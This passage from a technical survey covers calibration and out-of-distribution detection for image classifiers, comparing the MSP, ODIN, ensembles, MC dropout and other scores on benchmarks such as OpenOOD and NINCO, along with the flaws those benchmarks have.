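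Good calibration on clean images did not carry over to corrupted ones. Temperature scaling worked well on clean and slightly corrupted images, but its ECE rose sharply as the corruption got worse. Ensembles performed best under corruption on both datasets. MC dropout had a slightly lower median ECE on CIFAR-10, but ensembles were clearly better on the harder corruptions. Adding more networks to the ensemble, up to 50, improved results further, but the first five gave most of the improvement.

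On ImageNet, MC dropout improved calibration but slightly worsened the median Brier score, which also reflects accuracy. The median was 0.754 with MC dropout, 0.733 for the ordinary network and 0.667 for the ensemble.

Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in single CIFAR-10 networks to test whether ensembles do better simply because they have more weights. The wider networks were neither more accurate nor better calibrated under medium to strong corruption. But doubling the filters only about quadruples the number of weights, while an ensemble of ten networks has ten times as many as a single network. The test therefore doesn't settle whether a large enough single network could match an ensemble, as Abe and colleagues later argued it could.

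On MNIST, the variational network was the least accurate method on ordinary digits, but it had a much better Brier score than the others on strongly rotated or shifted ones because it was less often confident and wrong. It did not have this advantage on CIFAR-10, and Ovadia and colleagues found variational inference hard to get working on ImageNet. They warn that the methods' ranking on MNIST is a poor predictor of their ranking on other datasets.

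Most methods were confidently wrong on the printed letters, with low entropy, while the variational network had higher entropy. On house numbers, entropy was highest with temperature scaling and also high with ensembles. As in the 2016 ensemble experiments, the evidence is histograms, with no AUROC. A temperature above 1 raises the entropy of familiar images too, so high entropy on house numbers doesn't show that temperature scaling detects them better.

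### Calibration of newer networks

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, repeated the comparison of calibration methods on eight tasks with naturally occurring shifts, such as a change of hospital scanner or location. Ensembles of three networks were still better calibrated than their members. Adding a few unrelated pictures of textures to the images used for calibration helped single networks most, but it often worsened their calibration on familiar images and tended to worsen the calibration of ensembles.

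Temperature scaling also remains weak on corrupted images. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of satellite-image models, one model's ECE under heavy cloud was 40.0 points before temperature scaling and 40.3 after it. A temperature fitted only to clear images doesn't account for the effect of clouds.

Corruption can also reduce the calibration error. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that several recent networks are underconfident on clean ImageNet photographs. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time but had an ECE of 9.4 points. Corruption raises confidence relative to accuracy, which partly cancels out the underconfidence, so the ECE of these networks fell as the images got worse. Temperature scaling can then make calibration worse. For EVA, another recent network, it raised the ECE by 1.8 and 3.4 points at the two highest levels of corruption.

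### Flagging any prediction that is likely to be wrong

OOD detection counts accepting any familiar image as correct, even if the classifier gets that image wrong. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) argue that this conflicts with the usual purpose of detectors, which is to catch a classifier's errors. They propose failure detection instead, where the confidence score should be low whenever the prediction is wrong, whatever the cause.

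The change of goal affects which score is best. Suppose a correctly classified image has a score of 0.95, a misclassified familiar image has 0.55 and an OOD image has 0.60. This score is imperfect for OOD detection because it ranks the OOD image above the misclassified one. It is perfect for failure detection, since any threshold between 0.60 and 0.95 accepts only the correct prediction. Raising the misclassified image's score to 0.90 would improve OOD detection but make the error harder to catch.

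Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, observed this trade-off on a network trained on 200 ImageNet classes. The energy score was better than the MSP at separating images of these classes from wildlife photographs of other species, because it gave misclassified images of the 200 classes scores closer to those of correctly classified ones. It was no better than the MSP at separating the wildlife photographs from correctly classified images, and it was worse at detecting misclassifications.

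In failure detection, a system should reject both hard examples and new classes, so the objection that a low MSP doesn't distinguish between them no longer applies.

### The risk-coverage curve

Coverage is the share of images that a system accepts, and selective risk is the share of accepted predictions that are wrong. Lowering the confidence threshold raises coverage and usually risk as well. Suppose a classifier labels five images and its predictions, from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong.

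| Images accepted | Coverage | Errors accepted | Selective risk | Errors as a share of all five images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 40% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 60% | 1 | 33% | 20% |
| 4 | 80% | 1 | 25% | 20% |
| 5 | 100% | 2 | 40% | 40% |

The risk-coverage curve plots the fourth column against the second. The area under it, the AURC, is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage, about 19.7% here. Lower is better, and a perfect ranking, with both errors last, would give 13%.

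Unlike the AUROC, the AURC also depends on how many errors the classifier makes. Jaeger and colleagues consider this essential because some methods change the classifier. ConfidNet, which trains an extra part of the network to estimate whether a prediction is correct, had a better AUROC than MC dropout for separating correct from wrong predictions on CIFAR-100. But MC dropout made the classifier more accurate, and its AURC was better (6.7% against 7.3%, where lower is better).

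*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) argues that the AURC gives too much weight to the most confident errors. If the first error in the example moves from third place to first, the AURC rises from 19.7% to 49.7%. The paper proposes the AUGRC instead, which averages the last column of the table, where accepted errors are divided by all images rather than only the accepted ones. The same change raises the AUGRC from 16% to 24%. In a comparison of 13 scores, switching to the AUGRC substantially changed the ranking on five of six datasets.

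### Softmax confidence against specialised scores

Jaeger and colleagues compared scores from several research fields on everyday photographs, house numbers, wildlife pictures and tissue slides. Besides corrupted images, they tested images of new varieties of known classes, such as an unfamiliar breed of ape for a classifier trained to recognize apes. They also divided new classes into semantic shifts, where the new images resemble the training images in style and setting, and non-semantic shifts, where the whole context changes. When testing new classes, they left out the familiar images that the classifier misclassified.

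These AURC figures are for a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-100. They can be compared only within a row, because the risk depends on how many unfamiliar images the test contains.

| Test images | MSP | Maximum logit | MSP with MC dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 7.0% | 8.8% | 6.7% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-100 | 28.9% | 31.2% | 26.9% |
| CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 (semantic) | 31.2% | 31.8% | 31.1% |
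| CIFAR-100 with TinyImageNet (non-semantic) | 32.1% | 27.0% | 31.8% |
| CIFAR-100 with SVHN (non-semantic) | 53.3% | 54.4% | 54.6% |

Across the datasets, the MSP, with or without MC dropout, was best or close to best on everything except new classes. Scores designed for OOD detection, including the maximum logit, did best overall on non-semantic shifts, though not in every pairing, as the last row shows.

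Jaeger and colleagues conclude that the advantage of these scores already vanishes on semantic shifts, but their figures are more mixed. They also tested a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. When it was trained on CIFAR-100 and tested with CIFAR-10 images added, the Mahalanobis method did better than the MSP, with an AURC of 21.9% against 23.8%. On unfamiliar animals in wildlife pictures, it did much worse (36.0% against 26.7%).

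The results also cast doubt on the practical value of splitting uncertainty into two types. Mutual information didn't consistently beat the average entropy of the dropout passes on new classes, as it should have if it measured epistemic uncertainty as intended. For the CIFAR-10 network tested with house numbers, its AURC was 45.3%, worse than the 42.9% for the average entropy.

Rounding can make the MSP look worse than it is. Computers often store probabilities with 32 bits, which rounds very high ones to exactly 1 and gives different images the same score. For the vision transformer on CIFAR-10, switching to 64 bits raised the AUROC for separating correct from wrong predictions from 85.9% to 94.9%. Dividing the logits by a temperature before the softmax also reduces the rounding.

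All of these averages depend on the benchmark's mix of images. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026) points out that images from a deployed camera do not have the benchmark's fixed mix of corruption types and strengths, so the score that does better on the benchmark may not do better in use.

### Using two scores together

Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, tested a harder and more realistic case, in which a system has to reject both misclassified familiar images and OOD images. They also let the system use two thresholds, so that it accepts an image only if its MSP and a second score are both high enough. The table gives the AURC, which is again comparable only within a row. The ImageNet classifier is a vision transformer.

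| Classifier trained on | Unfamiliar images | MSP | Maximum logit | ODIN | MSP and ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | near-OOD | 20.3% | 20.4% | 22.0% | 20.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | far-OOD | 36.8% | 34.6% | 35.9% | 33.0% |
| ImageNet | near-OOD | 24.1% | 30.3% | 32.2% | 24.0% |
| ImageNet | far-OOD | 9.8% | 15.7% | 19.2% | 9.7% |

On its own, ODIN did better than the MSP only on the far-OOD images for CIFAR-100, even though Li and colleagues tuned it with OOD images. Adding ODIN to the MSP helped noticeably in that test and hardly at all in the others.

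The last column is optimistic, because this version of the AURC uses the test images themselves to pick the best pair of thresholds for each level of coverage, so the result can't be worse than for the MSP alone. Li and colleagues therefore also chose thresholds in advance for the MSP and another OOD score called ReAct, using CIFAR-10 as the OOD images, and then tested them with MNIST digits. The pair scored 26.0 on the F1 measure, which combines precision and recall, compared with 24.4 for the MSP alone and 24.9 for ReAct alone. Fitting the thresholds to the test images would have raised the scores to 31.9 for the pair, 27.2 for the MSP and 30.3 for ReAct. The pair beat the better single score by only 1.1 points with thresholds chosen in advance and 1.6 points with fitted ones.

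### Network design and the number of classes

In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025, revised February 2026), Claros Olivares and Brockmeier examined how the best detection score depends on the network. They trained a convolutional network from scratch and adapted a pretrained vision transformer to the same four datasets. They ranked the scores on each test and treated those without a statistically significant difference as tied.

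Scores based on the softmax probabilities were best at catching errors on familiar images with both networks, which agrees with Jaeger and colleagues. For detecting unfamiliar images, the best scores depended on the network. With the convolutional network, energy and the maximum logit were among the best on near-OOD images, while scores based on the position of an image's features did better on more distant ones. With the vision transformer, the most consistent scores used either the size of the network's gradients or how well a compressed description could reproduce the features.

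Claros Olivares and Brockmeier also report that MC dropout helps more when there are many classes. They compared the best AUGRC with and without 50 dropout passes on nine tests per dataset, one with familiar images only and eight with unfamiliar ones. MC dropout gave the better AUGRC on one test for CIFAR-10 (10 classes), five for CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and all nine for TinyImageNet (200 classes), where it lowered the AUGRC by 1% to 6%.

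The number of classes may not be the cause, because these datasets also contain different photographs. A fourth dataset allows a closer comparison because it groups the CIFAR-100 classes into far fewer broad ones, and MC dropout also did better in five of nine tests there. Each figure is the best result from several scores and training methods, so the networks with and without MC dropout often differed in other ways. In Jaeger and colleagues' experiments, which kept the score the same, MC dropout helped even with ten classes, lowering the AURC of the MSP on CIFAR-10 from 0.56% to 0.52%.

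## Tests on images of new classes

Failure detection treats misclassified images of familiar classes and images of new classes alike. Other tests measure only whether a score can pick out new classes, and many were run by researchers comparing existing methods rather than proposing their own. These tests gave less favourable results than the first experiments, partly because those early experiments gave detectors advantages they would not have in practice.

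### Tuning on one outlier set and testing on another

ODIN's inventors chose its settings with images from the same dataset that they later used for testing. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, designed a test that rules this out by using three datasets:

1. A network learns to classify the images of a source dataset, such as CIFAR-10.

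2. The detector's threshold and any other settings are fitted to separate held-out source images from a second dataset, the tuning outliers.

3. The detector then has to separate new source images from a third dataset, which played no part in the tuning.

Half the test images are familiar and half are not, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. Shafaei and colleagues used seven image datasets and two kinds of noise, and ran each method on all 308 compatible combinations of three of these. For comparison, they ran the usual two-dataset test on 46 pairs.

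An ordinary two-class network trained directly to tell source images from the tuning outliers was nearly perfect in the two-dataset test, but its accuracy fell to 68% on a third dataset. It had learned the differences between the first two datasets, which were of limited use for detecting other outliers. The methods with the most freedom to adapt to the tuning outliers generally lost the most accuracy.

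ODIN did best on larger and more varied images, but its average accuracy was still below 80%. Monte Carlo dropout (MC dropout) with seven passes was more accurate than an ensemble of five networks, the reverse of the 2016 result on digits and letters. A simple classifier that used the logits of one network did better than both. The maximum softmax probability (MSP) and the ensemble both had a lower average accuracy than a method that does not use the classifier and instead compares an image's pixels with those of the nearest training image. Good results on small, simple pictures such as digits raised that method's average, but its accuracy on larger photographs was close to chance.

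These accuracies depend on the threshold as well as on how well the scores rank images. Suppose familiar images have MSPs above 90%, the tuning outliers have about 40%, and the test outliers have about 80%. A threshold of 65%, halfway between the first two groups, accepts every test image, so its accuracy is 50%. Yet the AUROC is 100%, and a threshold set from familiar images alone would have worked. The test therefore shows how badly a threshold fitted to the wrong outliers can fail, but it may understate how good the ranking is.

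In tests of hundreds of networks on ImageNet, detection tended to improve with classification accuracy. Shafaei and colleagues had earlier concluded that a more accurate classifier does not make a better detector, because the MSP and ODIN worked better with the less accurate of their two network designs. But they measured accuracy on images from the training set, where it partly reflects memorisation.

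### Traces of resizing

Many of the best early results came from LSUN and TinyImageNet photographs shrunk to the size of CIFAR images for the ODIN experiments. Zhang and colleagues exclude these versions from OpenOOD v1.5 because the resizing left obvious artefacts that make detection trivial. A detector can succeed by reacting to the artefacts, whatever the pictures show.

That casts doubt on some of the largest gains reported for ODIN, Generalized ODIN and leave-out ensembles. With a CIFAR-10 network, ODIN improved on the MSP much less for CIFAR-100, whose images have the same format as CIFAR-10's, than for the shrunk photographs. The artefacts may not explain the whole difference, since CIFAR-100's subjects are also harder to tell from CIFAR-10's.

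### Familiar objects in unfamiliar sets

Test sets for ImageNet classifiers have a different fault, which is that some images meant to be out-of-distribution (OOD) show objects from ImageNet's 1,000 classes, because those classes cover so many common things. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random images from each commonly used test set and counted those showing an object from a known class.

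| OOD test set | Images that show a known class |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Sometimes the labels overlap. For example, Places has a class "hayfield" and ImageNet has a class "hay". In other cases, a picture happens to contain an object from an ImageNet class, as when a picture labelled "striped" shows a zebra.

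Errors of this kind penalise good classifiers. In one image of a flying fox, a vision transformer confidently recognised the oranges in the background, which are an ImageNet class. The test counted this as a failure to detect an unfamiliar image. A weaker network, ResNet-50, mistook the animal for a squirrel monkey, but its low confidence counted as a correct rejection.

Familiar images in a test set of supposedly unfamiliar ones can greatly raise the measured FPR95. If they make up 57% of the set, even a perfect detector that accepts 95% of familiar images has a measured FPR95 of about 54%. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the familiar images from Species, the FPR95 of a vision transformer fell by 25.6 percentage points with the MSP and by 33.2 with the Mahalanobis method, so those images had also made the difference between the two methods look smaller.

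Zhang and colleagues dropped Places and Species from their ImageNet benchmark but kept SSB-hard, because cleaning it changed the results less. With a ResNet-50, the MSP's AUROC on SSB-hard rose from 72.1% on all images to 75.6% on those that Bitterwolf and colleagues had confirmed as unfamiliar. On Species, the same restriction raised the AUROC from 75.2% to 84.4%.

The AUROC for a mixed set is a weighted average of the AUROCs for its parts, so these figures also show how the network scored the mislabelled images. For SSB-hard,

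72.1 ≈ 0.584 × 75.6 + 0.416 × A

which makes A about 67%. If the mislabelled images had looked like ordinary ImageNet photographs, A would be 50%. The network evidently found them less familiar than that, perhaps because the known object was small or partly hidden. The clean sample contains only 208 images, so the estimate is rough, but it suggests why SSB-hard can contain so many errors and change so little when they are removed. A better network that recognised those objects would lose more.

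To avoid the problem, Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), a set of 5,879 images in 64 classes, and checked every image themselves. They tested eleven detection methods on it with many networks and found that few improved consistently on the MSP. With one pretrained vision transformer, the maximum logit did clearly better than the MSP on average, but mainly because of the easier classes. Even the best combination of network and method, which used the Mahalanobis score, accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which resemble ImageNet's sea lions, and 84% of doughnuts, which it confused with bagels.

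They also tested plain synthetic images, like those a camera might produce when it fails or something covers the lens. Some methods that did well on photographs accepted all of these synthetic images. With one ConvNeXt network, the Mahalanobis method accepted every black, white and grey image, while the MSP rejected them all.

### How hard the unfamiliar classes are

The choice of unfamiliar classes can also favour one network over another. ImageNet-O contains images that a ResNet-50 classified with high confidence. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) tested 525 ImageNet classifiers on this dataset in *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet*, and ResNet-50 did worst.

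Researchers have proposed tests at eleven levels of difficulty, tailored to each network. They measure how hard each unfamiliar class is by the network's average MSP on 150 images of that class. They then sort the classes by this average, take groups of 1,000 neighbouring classes, from the lowest average to the highest, and test the detector on other images of the same classes.

Every network got worse as the difficulty rose, and at the hardest level detection was close to guessing. All the networks labelled more than half the pictures of viceroy butterflies as monarchs, which they closely resemble. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that 38.2% of this benchmark's images show a known class. A good network is confident about such images, so they are probably concentrated at the hardest levels, where they make detection look worse than it is.

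Zhang and colleagues object that tailoring gives each combination of network and score its own test images, which makes comparisons between them ambiguous.

### The OpenOOD results

*OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced a common set of tests because researchers often reported results only on datasets where their methods did well. The first release covered 35 methods, mostly on small images. Version 1.5 added large-scale tests on ImageNet and stricter rules for tuning.

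For the CIFAR tests, Zhang and colleagues trained an 18-layer residual network three times on each dataset and averaged the results. The near-OOD images come from the other CIFAR dataset and TinyImageNet. The far-OOD images are digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. For ImageNet, they used a pretrained ResNet-50. The near-OOD images come from SSB-hard and NINCO, and the far-OOD images come from iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O.

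Methods with adjustable settings, such as ODIN, may tune them on a small set of OOD images whose classes do not appear in the test. However, these images come from the same source as one of the test sets, which is TinyImageNet in the CIFAR tests and OpenImage-O in the ImageNet test.

Each cell gives the AUROC for near-OOD images, then far-OOD images. The last row shows the best result in each test among all methods that train without OOD images, so its results come from several methods.

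| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0% / 90.7% | 80.3% / 77.8% | 76.0% / 85.2% |
| MSP with temperature scaling | 88.1% / 91.0% | 80.9% / 78.7% | 77.1% / 87.6% |
| Maximum logit | 87.5% / 91.1% | 81.1% / 79.7% | 76.5% / 89.6% |
| ODIN | 82.9% / 88.0% | 79.9% / 79.3% | 74.8% / 89.5% |
| Generalized ODIN | 89.1% / 95.5% | 77.2% / 85.7% | 70.8% / 85.5% |
| Best without OOD training images | 92.7% / 96.7% | 81.1% / 88.4% | 78.2% / 95.7% |

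ODIN was worse than the MSP on near-OOD images in all three tests. With far-OOD images, it did better than the MSP on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet but worse on CIFAR-10, where it had seemed strongest in 2017. The networks and tuning also differ from the original ones, so the new test images are only one possible reason for the different results.

ODIN's largest gain on ImageNet was on Textures, whose images differ from ordinary photographs of objects in overall appearance. The AUROC there rose from 82.4% to 89.0%. On SSB-hard, whose classes come from the larger collection that ImageNet was drawn from, the AUROC fell slightly, from 72.1% to 71.7%. Judging by the averages, it fell further on NINCO, from about 80.0% to 77.8%. In the DomainNet experiment, ODIN had also been better at detecting a new style than a new class.

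The high temperature may explain part of this pattern. Suppose that, among 1,000 classes, a familiar image has one logit of 15 and the rest at zero, while a near-OOD image has two logits of 15 because it resembles two known classes. The MSP is almost 100% for the first image and 50% for the second. At a high temperature, the score depends on the mean lead of the top logit over the others, which is 15 for the first image and 14.98 for the second, so the tie between the top two classes barely affects it. This insensitivity helps when the model splits its probability between two breeds for a familiar dog, so whether it improves detection overall depends on which case is more common.

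ODIN's input perturbation seems to have added little on ImageNet. The maximum logit, which needs only one pass through the network and no tuning, matched ODIN on far-OOD images and did better on near-OOD ones. Temperature scaling, with a temperature chosen for calibration, improved on the MSP for near-OOD and far-OOD images on all three datasets, but by no more than 2.4 points.

Generalized ODIN detected far-OOD images much better than the MSP in the CIFAR tests but had the lowest near-OOD score in the table on both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Some methods that change the training were fine-tuned for only 30 epochs on ImageNet, which may have lowered their scores.

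Newer methods beat the MSP by 6 to 11 points on far-OOD images. On near-OOD images, their lead is 4.7 points on CIFAR-10, 2.2 on ImageNet and less than one on CIFAR-100, where the best method is the maximum logit. The best method also varies by test. ASH, which removes many activations in a late layer, was best on ImageNet but had a near-OOD AUROC of 75.3% on CIFAR-10, almost 13 points below the MSP.

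Better training improves detection with both old and new scores. AugMix, which trains the network on mixtures of altered copies of each image, raised the near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet from 76.0% to 77.5% for the MSP and from 78.2% to 82.2% for ASH. The 82.2% was the highest on the leaderboard Zhang and colleagues published. The MSP still held two of the top fifteen places, with networks trained in two different ways, and temperature scaling held one.

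### Ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout

The main OpenOOD v1.5 comparison includes neither deep ensembles nor MC dropout. Its entry "MCD" stands for maximum classifier discrepancy, a method that trains several classification layers to disagree on OOD images.

*Diversifying Deep Ensembles* reports OpenOOD results for an ordinary deep ensemble on CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of 91.1% on near-OOD images and 93.6% on far-OOD images. Both are about three points above the MSP's figures in the table. But the networks differed, and the OpenOOD releases use somewhat different far-OOD datasets, so the ensemble may not account for the whole gap.

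However, *Out-of-Distribution Detection via Deep Multi-Comprehension Ensemble* (2024) found that ensembling networks that differed only in their random starting weights did not significantly improve near-OOD detection on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. Training the members with different objectives, so that they represent images differently, raised the AUROC by 5.3% over the ordinary ensemble.

*A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) found that ensembles detect near-OOD images better than the MSP of one network. Unexpectedly, the advantage came from the ensemble's higher confidence on familiar images, as it was about as confident as the single network on unfamiliar ones. Averaging predictions can't raise the MSP above the members' average, so the members must have been more confident on familiar images than the single network, perhaps because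 of how they were trained.

Salehi and colleagues found that MC dropout had at most a slight advantage on some datasets and took 40 times as long to run as the MSP.

### Accepting familiar classes in a new style

The standard OpenOOD test uses ordinary photographs for the familiar classes. Zhang and colleagues also ran a "full-spectrum" version, in which the detector must still accept familiar classes after a covariate shift. They expanded the in-distribution (ID) set with corrupted photographs, drawings and other renditions of ImageNet classes, and newly collected ordinary photographs. They left the OOD images unchanged.

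The MSP's AUROC on ImageNet fell from 76.0% to 60.8% for near-OOD images and from 85.2% to 72.3% for far-OOD ones. Most other methods also lost more than ten points on near-OOD images. AugMix training raised the MSP's AUROC only to 63.1% for near-OOD images and 74.6% for far-OOD ones. The best near-OOD result, 69.7%, came from combining AugMix with SHE, a score that compares an image's features with a stored pattern for each class.

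Zhang and colleagues count it as an error to flag a drawing of a dog as novel, since this prevents the classifier from using what it has learned about dogs. But the classifier's accuracy fell from 76.2% to 54.4% when the shifted images were included, so it mislabelled nearly half the images. A system meant to catch wrong labels would be right to reject many of these images, but doing so lowers its full-spectrum score.

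### Pretrained networks

Changing the network can affect detection more than changing the score. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Mukhoti, Lin et al., 2022) cites results for vision transformers pretrained on a large image collection and then fine-tuned on CIFAR. These networks reached an AUROC of about 96% on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 and over 99.5% on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, which leaves almost no room for further progress on these tests.

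Mukhoti and colleagues trained an image generator to make harder test images. They rewarded it for pictures that resemble the training images but on which the members of an ensemble disagree. Both the transformers and deep ensembles did worse on these pictures than on the usual datasets, even though the generator favoured images that an ensemble should detect. Some of the pictures may belong to a known class, because disagreement between networks is an imperfect sign of a new class.

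Pretraining also helped on NINCO. The MSP's performance rose roughly with a network's classification accuracy, and networks pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21K collection did better than others of similar accuracy. Pretraining helped even more with scores that use the network's features. Bitterwolf and colleagues found no substantially different benefit for classes that overlap with ImageNet-21K, which suggests that the networks did not do better simply because they had seen those classes during pretraining. The type of pretraining mattered, however, and some of the most accurate networks were surprisingly poor detectors.

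Vision-language models such as CLIP learn from captioned images. They can classify an image without further training by comparing it with the names of the classes, and the strength of the best match serves as the detection score. Galil and colleagues found that the best CLIP model used in this way beat 96% of the other networks they tested and did well at the easier levels. On NINCO, it did clearly worse than ordinary ImageNet classifiers. The two results are compatible because NINCO's classes were chosen to be difficult. Both date from 2023 and may not apply to the larger vision-language models released since.

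### Plankton and apple leaves

Tests on specialised images show whether these rankings hold outside the standard collections. Han and colleagues built a plankton benchmark, training networks on 54 classes from Daya Bay in southern China. They tested the networks on three groups of other images: 26 other kinds of plankton (near-OOD); bubbles, fragments and other particles from the same cameras; and unrelated public datasets such as CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The table gives the AUROCs.

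| Method | Other plankton | Bubbles and particles | Unrelated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 94.4% | 93.5% | 87.6% |
| MC dropout | 93.7% | 92.7% | 86.7% |
| MSP with temperature scaling | 94.8% | 92.2% | 89.8% |
| ODIN | 94.2% | 92.7% | 96.8% |
| ViM | 96.3% | 97.6% | 99.97% |

ODIN again helped only when the whole style of the image changed. It beat the MSP by nine points on unrelated images but was slightly worse on all images from the plankton cameras. MC dropout was a little worse than the MSP throughout. The MSP was worse at rejecting unrelated photographs than unfamiliar plankton, so "far" images are not always easier to detect.

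ViM, the best method overall, combines the logits with a measure of how much of an image's features lies outside the directions typical of the training images. It was 1.9 points better than the MSP on other plankton and 12 points better on unrelated images. But on ImageNet's near-OOD images, it was four points worse than the MSP.

Han and colleagues report each method's result with the network that worked best for it, which makes all the figures somewhat optimistic. Because ODIN takes a lot of computation, they tried it with only three of the nine networks, which put it at a disadvantage.

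The MSP can also fail almost completely. In *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, Shah (2026) adapted a pretrained 18-layer network to recognise five conditions of apple leaves, including scab, rust and healthy leaves. The network's balanced accuracy was 93.4%, but the MSP's AUROC was only 77.5% on textures, 48.2% on cars and 41.5% on flowers. The paper also gives 58% for flowers, without explaining the difference, but that is still little better than guessing. Cars should be an easy case for a leaf classifier, but the network was at least as confident about them as about leaves.

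When Shah scored the flowers by how far their features lay from those of the nearest training images, the same network reached an AUROC of 81%. Although the study is small, this result suggests that the failure lay in the softmax confidence, since the network's features still distinguished most flowers from leaves.

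## The argument that classifier uncertainty answers a different question

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that a classifier's uncertainty concerns which known label fits an image, whereas detection requires knowing whether the image comes from another source. They therefore argue that there is no simple fix for failures like that of the apple-leaf classifier, which was at least as confident about cars as about leaves, although a better score may have been all that classifier needed. The extended version of their paper, *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, contains the experiments behind their argument.

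### A car-truck classifier and a dog

The argument has four steps.

1. Training rewards a classifier only for telling its own classes apart. The classifier has no reason to learn what distinguishes those classes from everything else.

2. Its uncertainty is therefore label uncertainty, meaning doubt about which known label applies.

3. Label uncertainty can be low for an unfamiliar image that shares features with one known class, and high for a familiar image that fits several.

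4. If a familiar and an unfamiliar image have the same features, no score computed from those features or from the logits can separate them. Some errors therefore remain whatever the score.

Li and colleagues trained LeNet-5 to distinguish cars from trucks in CIFAR-10, then showed it dogs. The network classified the dogs as trucks with high confidence, nearly identical to its confidence on real trucks. The dogs evidently shared whatever features the network used to separate trucks from cars.

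A small network with only two classes is an extreme case, but an 18-layer network that classified airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy had a similar problem with dogs. Dogs more closely resemble a class the network had learned. Its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis method detected dogs with an AUROC of 53.7%.

Bayes' rule shows what is missing. Let p(x) be how common an image x is among familiar images, q(x) how common it is among unfamiliar ones, and π the share of unfamiliar images in use. Then

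P(unfamiliar | x) = π·q(x) / (π·q(x) + (1 − π)·p(x))

Even a perfect classifier estimates only the probability of each label given x, which determines neither p(x) nor q(x). Suppose π is 50% and the classifier gives two images the same 90% probability of "truck". If the first is ten times as common among familiar images as among unfamiliar ones, and the second is ten times as common among unfamiliar images, their chances of being unfamiliar are 9% and 91%.

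Label probabilities aren't guaranteed to detect out-of-distribution images, but they can still be useful. Pearce and colleagues found that a network that learns to separate known classes also tends to filter out images that lack those classes' features, though only experiments can show how much error remains.

### Familiar images with several valid labels

Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from more than one class, such as a keyboard and a mouse on the same desk. Li and colleagues identified these photographs from human annotations and found that five networks were much less certain about them than about other ImageNet photographs. When they compared only these photographs with ImageNet-OOD, a collection of images from classes outside ImageNet's 1,000, the AUROC was about 60%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

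This test used the familiar images most likely to cause trouble, so it doesn't measure performance on an ordinary mix of images. It does support the claim that these scores respond to doubt about the label.

Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) provide broader evidence in *One Model, Many Behaviors*. They applied 21 existing detectors to 56 ResNet-50 networks, each trained on ImageNet by a different method. The table shows average AUROCs for three scores. KNN measures how far an image's features are from those of the nearest training images, and GRAM uses statistics of the activity in many layers.

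| Score | Correctly classified against misclassified familiar images | Correctly classified against unfamiliar images | Misclassified against unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.8% | 90.7% | 67.7% |
| KNN | 63.2% | 89.1% | 84.0% |
| GRAM | 50.0% | 89.7% | 89.7% |

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) largely fails to distinguish misclassified familiar images from unfamiliar ones, as the argument predicts. GRAM is no better than chance at finding misclassified images, yet it separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones equally well whether or not the familiar ones were classified correctly. The same networks therefore contain information that separates misclassified images from unfamiliar ones much better than the softmax does. But these averages include easy cases such as handwritten digits and synthetic images, so they don't show that GRAM solves near-OOD detection.

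### Unfamiliar images with a confident label

The "striped" images in the Textures dataset are an example of the opposite error. Li and colleagues found that logit-based scores from networks trained on ImageNet detected them about as well as guessing would. Some of these images may show zebras, which are an ImageNet class, so it would be correct to score them as in-distribution. But such images probably don't explain the whole result. If a quarter of the images were ordinary in-distribution ones, with an AUROC of 50%, the other three-quarters would also have to average 50% to give that result overall.

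"Striped" is also a single class chosen to illustrate a failure. In the OpenOOD tests, the MSP of a ResNet-50 had an AUROC of 82.4% on the whole Textures dataset.

Li and colleagues measured FPR95 for 14 ImageNet models on ImageNet-OOD, Textures and the plants of iNaturalist. The MSP accepted 66.5% of unfamiliar images on average, and the maximum logit, entropy and energy score all accepted more than 60%. But the rates varied widely between models. On Textures, the FPR95 of the MSP was 71.0% for a ResNet-18 and 48.0% for the largest vision transformer, and the maximum logit reduced these to 57.1% and 34.4%.

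A high FPR95 doesn't by itself show that the network was confident about the unfamiliar images. The threshold must be low enough to accept 95% of familiar images, including many ambiguous ones, so it also accepts more unfamiliar images. Low confidence on familiar images and high confidence on unfamiliar ones therefore compound to raise FPR95.

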